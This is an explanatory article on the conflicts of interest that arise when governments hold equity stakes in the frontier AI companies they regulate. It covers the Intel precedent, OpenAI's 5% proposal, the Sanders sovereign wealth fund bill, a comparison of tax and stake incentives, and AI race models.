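# Conflicts of interest when governments own shares in the AI companies they regulate

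## Proposals for governments to own part of AI companies

A government has a public equity stake in a company when it, or a fund it controls, owns shares in that company. During 2026, American politicians and AI executives proposed that the federal government acquire such stakes in frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general AI models. The proposed stakes ranged from about 1% to 50%. Most supporters wanted the public to share in the money they expected AI to make. But the same government also has a say in how, and sometimes whether, these companies release their models.

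A government that bought shares in an AI company would add the role of shareholder to several it already has. It is a safety regulator that examines AI models before companies release them to the public. It is a competition authority that can oppose a merger or sue a company that abuses its dominance. It is also a customer. R&D World described a June 2026 directive that set up a framework for getting the most advanced AI systems to soldiers and intelligence staff. Finally, the government promotes the industry. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI) lists the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and the rise in Intel's share price among the president's achievements.

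One official can hold several of these roles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has reviewed AI models. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Lutnick wanted any government shares in AI companies to go into a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Mueller also reported that Lutnick had negotiated federal stakes in other industries and was leading the administration's work on the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026.

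A government that owns shares in an AI company could lose billions of dollars on paper from a single regulatory decision. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its first public share sale in November 2026, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A 5% holding would be worth $75 billion. If a reviewer held back a model and the share price fell by a tenth, the government would lose $7.5 billion on paper, or $75 billion if it held 50%. The Treasury already has an interest in the company's success because the federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profit, and for a very profitable company that claim is worth more than a 5% stake. But a company that makes losses pays little or no tax on profits, while its shares have a price every trading day, and the official whose decision moved that price is easy to identify.

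Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told Reuters in a report carried by The Financial Express that a government with shares starts to care more about its investment paying off than about its ability to protect the public.

### What a share gives its owner

CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that an owner of 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its profits and assets, though most real deals are more complicated. The owner can make money from dividends, when the company pays out profit, or from selling the shares at a gain. AI developers spend what they earn on computing, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from them for a very long time. A government's return would therefore depend almost entirely on the share price for years.

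Most shares also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter. Some companies issue shares with extra votes to their founders, so 5% of the equity may carry much less than 5% of the votes. A shareholder can get a board seat by having enough votes to elect a director or through a contract that grants one. The seat matters partly because directors see internal forecasts, incident reports and launch plans, while ordinary shareholders in a listed company see only what it publishes.

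A government can take these rights together or separately. A voting stake gives it a claim on money and votes, plus board seats if the stake is large enough. A passive stake gives it mainly the claim on money, with no board seat and with votes that are absent, capped or committed in advance. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto named decisions, whatever its share of the profits, even if that is zero. The United States received one as a condition of approving the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel (IANS, 2026). Some federal deals instead use warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now.

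The conflict of interest depends on the type of share the government holds. A government with a passive stake cannot steer the company from inside, but it gains when the share price rises, so it is still tempted to regulate gently. A golden share with no claim on profit removes that temptation but raises the problem of who decides when to use the veto and for what purpose.

### The Intel stake

The best-known precedent was Intel. In August 2025 the federal government took 9.9% of the company in an $8.9 billion deal. It converted grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law that subsidises chip factories, into shares rather than asking Congress for new money. According to CSIS, the government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That makes the stake close to passive, though how close depends on which matters the agreement excludes.

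The formal terms of the government's stake in Intel have not kept officials out of the company's business. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby recount a New York Times story in which Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Apple's Tim Cook and Elon Musk, and asked them to add Intel to their list of chip suppliers. A government with a passive stake can use its influence to help the company in this way without a vote or a director on the board, so limits on its voting rights do not prevent it.

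The deal looks like a financial success. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, although chip stocks generally had also done well. Mallaby pointed out that Intel had meanwhile cut about 15% of its workforce, even though job creation was one of the stated aims of the 2022 law. He added that the government will realize the gain only if it sells its shares, which he does not expect.

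Intel is the largest investment in a growing federal portfolio. The Council's tracker, which Patterson and Mallaby cite, listed 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion, in businesses from rare earths to nuclear energy. Several departments are making these deals separately. The legal basis for the stakes is uncertain. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company, and a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for the stakes after the fact.

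Federal shares in the leading AI companies would be the government's first in an industry's most dominant firms, as American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, observed. Among the companies in which the government already holds shares, Intel was a struggling manufacturer and the mining companies are small.

### From OpenAI's wealth fund to the 5% offer

The idea of government ownership came from inside the industry. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), OpenAI first took it to the White House in 2025, more than a year before the company's offer of a 5% stake became public. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI.

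On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that AI companies might give the public an ownership stake. He called this a partnership with the American people and promised to meet executives soon. Five days later, he said the plan would make the public "very rich" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). The basic terms were still vague. Fortune (2026) described a voluntary scheme in which companies would donate a small stake, between 1% and 5% according to industry sources. R&D World, drawing on Reuters and the news site NOTUS, reported that officials had talked to companies about buying shares.

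Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects the conflict of interest as well as where the money goes, which is how Mueller presents it. A fund needs an ownership function, the part of government that votes the shares, appoints directors and sets financial targets. If the shares belonged to millions of children, the government might not have an ownership function, depending on who voted the shares. Elected officials would still face complaints from many parents whenever the share price fell.

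Most of the industry showed little enthusiasm for the idea. Executives at Microsoft and Meta spoke against it in the same weeks. Trump had promised a meeting with chief executives, but it had not taken place by 17 June.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. According to a Reuters summary published by CTV News, OpenAI proposed that every leading American AI developer give the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Chief executive Sam Altman had raised the proposal with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's latest valuation of $852 billion. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary. Axios judged that a deal would probably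 need an act of Congress, because the AI developers have no CHIPS Act grants to convert into shares.

Observers disagreed about why OpenAI would offer this. OpenAI says it wants to spread the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to win favour. Mallaby, who thinks OpenAI's finances are weaker than they appear, reads the offer as a signal to the market that the government will help the company find customers. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before a share listing could ease investors' concerns about regulation. If investors would pay more for a company because the government owns part of it, some of them must expect the government to treat it more favourably.

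Anthropic leaned towards taxation. It said it was exploring a "digital dividend", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector, and chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income. The company did not rule out ownership, and in its June policy framework it also mentioned sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. A tax brings the government revenue without giving it votes, directors or shares that could lose value. But the government still has an interest in the industry's growth, since it can come to rely on tax revenue as easily as on dividends. Two law professors proposed a middle option, a tax paid in stock that would leave the government with a stake too small for control.

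### The Sanders bill

The largest and most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would place a one-time tax on large AI companies and require them to pay it in shares. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or the sale of AI models trained above a set scale.

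The tax works by dilution. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The company would also owe the fund one new share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to staff. The fund would receive half of each class of share, including any with extra votes, so founders could not use such shares to outvote it. With half the votes, the fund could block any resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

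An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could own no interest in a covered company, could not have worked for one in the two years before appointment, and could not take a job at one for five years afterwards.

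These rules deal with the commissioners' private interests, but not with the interests of the commission itself. The commission must manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among the AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The U.S. Senate text does not rank these goals, and at least two of them would conflict in a decision to delay a profitable but risky model.

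The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares in that company allow. Directors normally have to act in the company's interest, but the fund's directors could lawfully pursue the five public goals even where that costs the company and its other shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This rule protects competition, but a court might read it to forbid the commission from voting for the same release delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, one of the things an owner concerned about safety would most want to do.

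Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 a person. Raising that much cash would be difficult. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and that the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Because dividends go to all shareholders and the fund would own half the shares, companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders conceded that many AI companies are not yet profitable. OpenAI's internal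 documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to figures from The Information cited by Fortune (2026).

If the money did arrive, the payout would rise and fall with the share prices of the companies that the government regulates, giving every household a reason to follow those prices. The bill addresses one form of the resulting pressure by barring the use of the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could still use other money to do so.

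The bill would also require the Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, to make companies with both AI and other businesses separate them within 90 days, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. It would not create a new safety regulator. Sanders wants the public to use its shares to do much of a regulator's work; he told Roll Call that the public needs the ability to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

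### What has been transferred by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that any frontier AI developer has given or sold shares to the US government under these proposals, and no term sheet is public. The latest official account is the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for Congress dated 28 August. It reported that the White House talks had produced no published details as of July.

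The Sanders bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service said that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without compensation would be an obvious ground.

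Some AI companies have also begun selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. This allows members of the public to own part of the company directly rather than through a government. OpenAI filed confidential draft papers in June but said then that it had not decided on timing, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

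Now that Anthropic is listed, it is simpler for the federal government to acquire a stake, because it could buy shares on the market with an appropriation. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, bought shares privately when it co-led the company's February funding round (Fortune, 2026). A donation of new shares to the government would be harder, because it would now dilute pension funds and small savers as well as founders and venture capitalists, and these shareholders could see the cost in the share price that day.

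### Four positions on ownership and oversight

Critics such as Chilson expect ownership to lead to regulatory forbearance, in which the regulator chooses not to apply rules or penalties that it could apply, because strictness would cost the government money. A second group worries more about rivalry between countries. It expects a government with shares in an AI developer to treat the company as a national champion, favouring it because it represents the country in international competition, and so to rush its work and protect it. Sanders and others who want voting stakes believe that votes, directors and inside information would give the public more control over dangerous decisions than outside regulation can. A fourth view is that the effect of ownership depends mainly on whether the officials who vote the shares are independent of the officials who judge the models.

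## The case that an owner becomes a soft regulator

Critics of government stakes in AI companies argue that officials with a financial reason to go easy on a company will hold back fewer of its models, open fewer investigations and settle for smaller penalties. In NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Knowledge, warned of a government "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" because enforcement could reduce the value of its own investment.

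People who disagree about how much to regulate AI share this worry. The R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two free-market think tanks, want light regulation, while Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants much more. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the media company Bloomberg, expects a stake to turn Washington from a regulator into an investor that wants profits. S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, supports small passive stakes, so his warning is harder to dismiss as hostility to state ownership. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that AI companies could use their shares to buy "political indulgence". A state that owned part of a company might hesitate to investigate it, hold it liable for harmful products or break it up. Kalash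 adds that for a company with an enormous valuation, a small slice of equity may cost less than punitive regulation or an antitrust case.

### How a stake could change a safety decision

In 2026 the federal government could already delay a model's release without owning shares in the company that built it. In June the White House asked OpenAI to slow the rollout of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyber capability. According to *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter essay by Scenarica on this conflict of interest, OpenAI gave the model only to about twenty vetted partners while the government reviewed it. If the Treasury had owned 5% of OpenAI, the officials who asked for that delay would have been lowering the value of a public asset.

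Government ownership can make a reviewer more lenient without anyone ordering it. Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack rarely give a clean pass or fail, so a reviewer usually has several defensible options. A reviewer who knows how much a delay would cost the Treasury can ask for two weeks of further testing instead of two months and justify the choice on technical grounds. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, expect this kind of hesitation from regulators whose rules could lower the valuation of a government-backed company.

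The manager of the government's shares could also pressure the safety agency from outside. Scenarica describes a hypothetical meeting where officials from several agencies discuss a six-month hold with the fund manager. The manager has a duty to protect returns, so pointing out the cost of the hold is part of the job and not a sign of corruption. Scenarica argues that professional reviewers would resist this pressure in any single case but would gradually become more lenient over a hundred cases.

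That drift can happen only if the manager has a say in safety decisions, or at least access to the people who make them. A fund that learned of a hold when the public did could not argue against it beforehand. The drift also depends on the manager's instructions. Scenarica treats the commission in the Sanders bill as a manager focused on returns, although public safety is also one of the commission's goals.

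Cabinet officials have their own reasons to want a high share price, since those who have taken credit for a gain will have to explain any later loss. The White House has called the Intel stake a "direct windfall" for taxpayers, according to NOTUS. Fortune (2026) described a hope behind the administration's deals that returns like those of the best venture capitalists could eventually reduce the federal deficit. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) judged that the president was pursuing AI stakes for profit and not out of populism.

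In countries with many state-owned companies, ministers often press those companies for dividends to help fund the budget. AI developers will probably pay no dividends for years, so American officials would worry about the companies' valuations instead, especially when the government wanted to sell or an election was close.

Officials may also want something other than money. The R Street Institute points out that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government that wants jobs or new data centres from an AI company could offer lighter regulation in return, though it could do that without owning shares.

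R Street's closest historical parallel is Deutsche Telekom, which Germany privatised in 1996 while keeping a substantial stake. In R Street's account, the company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind Scandinavia in broadband. If the government wrote gentle rules because it owned shares, this is the softness Purser fears. But the comparison with Scandinavia does not isolate the effect of ownership, because for many of those years the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor and the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Telia. R Street's other cases, Airbus and Renault, are about governments interfering in business decisions, not about soft regulation.

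### Rescuing a developer that runs out of money

OpenAI loses money, and Warren has asked the company and the administration whether taxpayers will end up paying its bills. In a letter to Sam Altman dated 28 January, Warren (2026) compared OpenAI's spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years with its annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025. She calculated that the company would fall up to $300 billion short even if it reached its own target of $200 billion in yearly sales by 2030. Her estimate is rough because it leaves out money from investors and all costs other than the commitments. She accused OpenAI of preparing to fall back on "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

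The letter came after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing data-centre chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Warren answered that Altman had not rejected loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole, which would greatly benefit OpenAI.

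Warren has complained about loans and guarantees, and Quartz reports that she also thinks a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful incentive to rescue the company if it got into trouble, and to be lenient about safety in the meantime. In her letter of 8 June, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Warren does not mention stakes, but she links weak oversight to the risk of a bailout. She criticises the administration for making its review of new models optional, and asks how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the council of regulators responsible for financial stability, would keep families from having to bail out the industry.

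A possible rescue matters for safety because a regulator's hold on a model could push a weak company into failure. A developer that has to raise money every few months cannot easily absorb a missed launch. Officials would then have to choose between paying for a rescue, writing off the public's shares, and approving the model, which would cost the government nothing that day.

A small stake, however, gives the government little financial reason to pay for a rescue. The owner of 5% of a company receives at most 5% of whatever a rescue saves for shareholders, and lenders are paid first. Governments also rescue companies in which they own no shares. Patterson and Mallaby recall that the US government ended up with about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis. It acquired those shares by rescuing the companies and had sold them by about 2013. Officials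 stepped in because they feared the failures would damage the rest of the economy.

A stake could still make a rescue more likely by changing what investors expect. If lenders agree with Mallaby that a stake signals Washington will keep OpenAI from failing, they would charge less interest, the company could borrow more, and its failure would do more damage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation as well as against a failure to make profits. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, says that companies with government stakes might seek bailouts if an AI bubble burst.

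Kalash would have the deal state that the company gets no automatic rescue and no exemption from insolvency law. Such terms would make a rescue more embarrassing, but a president and Congress could set them aside in a financial crisis.

### Whether AI is a harder case than banks or oil

Governments have long owned shares in banks and oil companies that they also regulate. Scenarica argues that AI would be harder to handle than either. It says regulators and shareholders both want banks to be solvent and oil wells to be productive, whereas an AI regulator must sometimes keep the product off the market. Alaska could build a fund on oil revenue because it never had to decide whether the oil was too dangerous to sell.

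This contrast is too sharp. Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. When a regulator demands more of it, the bank can sell new shares, which dilutes the existing owners, keep profits it would have paid out as dividends, or lend less and earn less. A safer bank may leave its owners better off in the long run, but they lose money now, and so does a government that is one of them. The losses are even plainer in mining, where an inspector who closes a coal pit because of methane stops all of its production, and an old pit may never reopen.

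The federal government also suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for several months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, even though it earned royalties from the oil. Drug regulators routinely keep products off the market.

Scenarica's reading of history also fits poorly with its argument. It says that governments which owned what they regulated nearly always let the owner's interest outweigh the regulator's, but also that these arrangements mostly held because the two interests did not conflict. If the interests had not conflicted, neither could have outweighed the other. Scenarica cites no regulatory decision to support either claim.

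AI may still be the harder case, for a reason Scenarica does not stress. Oil left in the ground for six months is still there afterwards, so the owner mainly loses the use of the money in the meantime. A frontier model held back for six months can lose its lead over rival models, and with it much of its potential revenue.

AI reviewers also have more discretion than bank or mine regulators. The law limits a bank's capital ratio and the methane level in a mine, so an outsider can see when an official ignores a violation. American federal law sets no such limit on how much help a model may give to someone planning a cyberattack. Because the June 2026 executive order made the review of new models voluntary, an official can be lenient by not asking for a delay, and critics would have no waived rule or cancelled fine to point to.

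### How much a stake adds to the government's existing interest

An example with round numbers shows the size of the incentive. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If a safety hold lowered the company's value by 10%, the public's shares would lose $4.26 billion. Scenarica puts the loss in the same case at "more than two billion dollars", which is about half the correct figure.

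A 10% fall is large for a delay alone. Suppose investors discount future profits at 10% a year, treating $110 next year as worth $100 today. Delaying every future profit by six months would then lower the company's value by a little under 5%. For the fall to reach 10%, investors would also have to expect lost customers or more holds later.

The government would lose money from the same hold even if it owned no shares, because it taxes profits. If a claim on profits makes regulators more lenient, a tax should do so too. This is a problem for critics who would rather the government tax AI companies than own shares in them. Axios quotes one of them, the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) lists broad-based taxes among the better alternatives to ownership.

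The government's tax claim on a company can be compared directly with its shareholding. Let t be the tax rate on profits and V the company's value to its shareholders, assumed to equal the present value of all future profits after tax. Profits before tax are then worth V/(1 − t), and the government's tax claim is worth tV/(1 − t). With V at $852 billion and t at 21%, the tax claim is worth about $226 billion. A hold that lowers all future profits by 10% therefore costs the Treasury about $22.6 billion in tax. Owning a 5% stake would add roughly a fifth to that loss.

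| Government stake | Value of the stake | Loss on the stake | Loss of future tax | Stake loss relative to tax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8.5 billion | $0.85 billion | $22.6 billion | 4% |
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion | $22.6 billion | 19% |
| 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | $22.6 billion | 188% |

A 50% stake, as in the Sanders bill, would bring the government's total loss to about $65 billion, almost three times the loss from tax alone. The government would lose as much through its stake as through tax if it owned about 27% of the company. On these figures, OpenAI's offer would add modestly to the financial interest the government already has through tax, while the Sanders plan would greatly increase it.

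The result assumes that OpenAI's valuation reflects its expected profits after tax, that the company will pay the full 21% tax on all its profits, and that the hold lowers profits by the same proportion every year. The tax rate is the weakest assumption. Warren's letter cites projections that OpenAI will make no profit until 2030, and companies can deduct past losses from later taxable profits. If OpenAI paid an average of 10% over its lifetime, the tax claim would be worth about $95 billion and the hold would cost the Treasury about $9.5 billion in tax. A 5% stake would then add 45% to that loss. Counting taxes on employees' pay and investors' gains would lower that percentage, because they increase the financial interest the government has without any shares.

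Competition would also offset some of the lost tax. If OpenAI's customers moved to Google or Anthropic during the hold, the Treasury would collect tax on those companies' extra profits. If American rivals picked up half of OpenAI's lost profit, the net tax loss would fall to about $11.3 billion. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would still lose $4.26 billion on them, which would add 38% to the tax loss.

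If the government owned 5% of every leading developer, it would lose little by holding back one company's model, because gains on its other shares would offset part of the loss. It would lose much more from a rule that slowed every company at once, so its shares would discourage industry-wide safety rules more than action against a single company. American Action Forum objects to such common ownership because government directors would have reason to manage the industry as a whole instead of making its companies compete.

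### Whether officials notice shares more than taxes

A loss of $4.26 billion is less than 0.1% of annual federal spending, which is about $7 trillion. A government that calmly weighed that loss against a serious danger to the public would not change its decision, especially since the stake accounts for only part of the loss. The argument that ownership softens regulation therefore has to rest on how individual officials experience the loss.

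If officials respond to losses that others can see and blame them for, a 5% stake in a company could influence them more than a claim on its future taxes five times as large. Listed shares have a daily price and can have a named manager whose reputation depends on it. A newspaper could report the same day that a regulator had cost the public $4 billion. No official has to answer for the tax that the company would have paid in 2035, because nobody records or manages it, and budget forecasters could not trace a small change in it to one safety decision.

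Existing federal stakes support this only in part. Intel's share price is public, and *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) values the government's holding at $42 billion. But Roytburg also found the government's investments as a whole difficult to trace. Jonathan Hillman, whose team at the Council on Foreign Relations built a tracker of the deals, told Patterson and Mallaby that the details are scattered and hard to find. Few people can blame an official for a loss on a holding they cannot find. A stake in an unlisted company is also less visible, because its price changes only when the company raises money or some of its shares are sold. On this reasoning, a government stake in a developer would put more pressure on regulators after the company listed its shares than before.

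The visibility of a government's stake could also restrain officials. Journalists and members of Congress who know that the government owns part of a company can look for favouritism in the government's safety decisions about it, while few people suspect a regulator of being lenient to increase future tax revenue.

A good test would compare safety decisions about one developer before and after the government acquired shares in it, and compare both with decisions about rivals it had no shares in. If visible shares matter, holds on the part-owned company's models should become rarer or shorter relative to holds on rival models with similar test results. The change should be larger where a named manager holds the shares than where they are spread across millions of children's accounts. If regulators are equally lenient with every profitable developer, tax revenue or the wish to promote the industry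 would explain the leniency better than ownership.

Such a test would take years, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and each makes only a few major releases a year. The government might also buy into companies it already favours, which would make ownership look more influential than it is. Older industries offer far more cases, and the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro have compared how regulators treat public and private facilities under the same American environmental laws. For AI, researchers could get an answer sooner from internal records. Minutes showing that fund managers attended release reviews, or a memo in which a reviewer cited the share price as a reason to shorten a hold, would be direct evidence that the stake had played a part in the safety decision.

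## The case that ownership makes governments race and protect their champion

Some critics expect a government that owns shares in an AI developer to go beyond lenient regulation, take the company's side and treat it as a national champion. They argue that the government would push the developer to move faster than foreign rivals and accept more danger in return. They also argue that it would shield the developer from competitors, other countries' rules and the government's own enforcement agencies. These two claims need separate evidence.

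A government could race without protecting its champion, and vice versa. It could press a developer to hurry while leaving it exposed to domestic competition, which can itself make a company hurry. It could also protect a developer so well that it slowed down, because a company with guaranteed contracts and no rivals has little reason to rush.

### Why governments want a champion

Kalash writes that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. Foreign governments saw that risk in June 2026, when American export controls took Anthropic's newest models off the market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that the largest training runs would soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. At that cost, a middle-sized country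 that wants its own frontier developer can probably support only one.

James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in the 1980s that when a few companies share a very profitable world market, a government can sometimes gain by subsidising a domestic one. The company expands, its foreign rival produces less, and the extra profit can exceed the cost of the subsidy. A government with shares collects part of that profit directly. But the gain depends on the other country not responding, and if both governments subsidise, both can end up worse off.

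Companies can also seek protection themselves. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that AI companies could use the government's seat on their boards to argue for regulations that keep new competitors out, or to gain an advantage in winning government contracts. Lutnick's calls asking technology companies to buy from Intel are a mild example of protection, although Washington was already subsidising Intel before it owned shares. The Civitas Institute argues that protected incumbents stagnate, and that customers who know the risks of competing AI products would serve the public better.

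### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model behind the first claim. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

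Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it dislikes another team winning. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it does win, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

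s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A high µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. That would matter for a government with directors at several labs, since the directors could pass this knowledge from one lab to another. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. When luck matters more, sharing the information often makes the race safer, because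 teams that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less hard. The finding about enmity still held after they changed the model.

### What a government stake does in the model

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to government shareholdings, although they did not consider that case. A government's stake in one lab could raise enmity between countries, because the government would lose money on its shares if a foreign lab won. More importantly, foreign governments could come to see the lab as an arm of the state and fear its success more than they would fear a private company's.

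If one fund held equal stakes in all of a country's labs, as OpenAI has proposed for the United States, hostility between those labs could fall, because the fund would profit equally whichever lab won. The effect on a lab's behaviour would depend on how much of the lab the fund owned.

Suppose two countries have three labs each, and µ is 2. A lab that cuts its safety reduces each of its five rivals' chances of winning by the same amount, so its average enmity towards them is what matters. Suppose also that each government buys the same percentage of every lab in its own country, and that each lab's managers weigh shareholders' interests by the size of their holdings. If every lab starts with an enmity of 0.5 towards every other, a 5% government stake lowers enmity between labs in the same country to 0.475, and a 50% stake lowers it to 0.25.

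| Government stake in every domestic lab | Enmity at home | Enmity abroad | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 5% | 0.475 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 50%, with foreign governments more hostile | 0.25 | 0.75 | 39% |

A 5% stake barely helps, and a rise in enmity abroad from 0.5 to 0.52 would cancel the benefit. Managers might also ignore a shareholder without votes, and then a passive stake would not help at all. A 50% stake halves the danger if foreign governments do not react, but makes the race more dangerous than before if enmity abroad rises above about 0.67. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why anyone judging a plan to calm competition at home also has to consider how the Chinese government would see it.

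Shared ownership across borders could reduce hostility between countries. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint public-private project, which he thinks would be less adversarial than projects run by single states or large technology companies. Agreeing on what a shared system should do is difficult, though. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that two nations that cannot agree may each prefer to build their own system, and then race each other.

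### One owner for competing labs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. A shareholder in all of these companies would lose little if customers switched between them.

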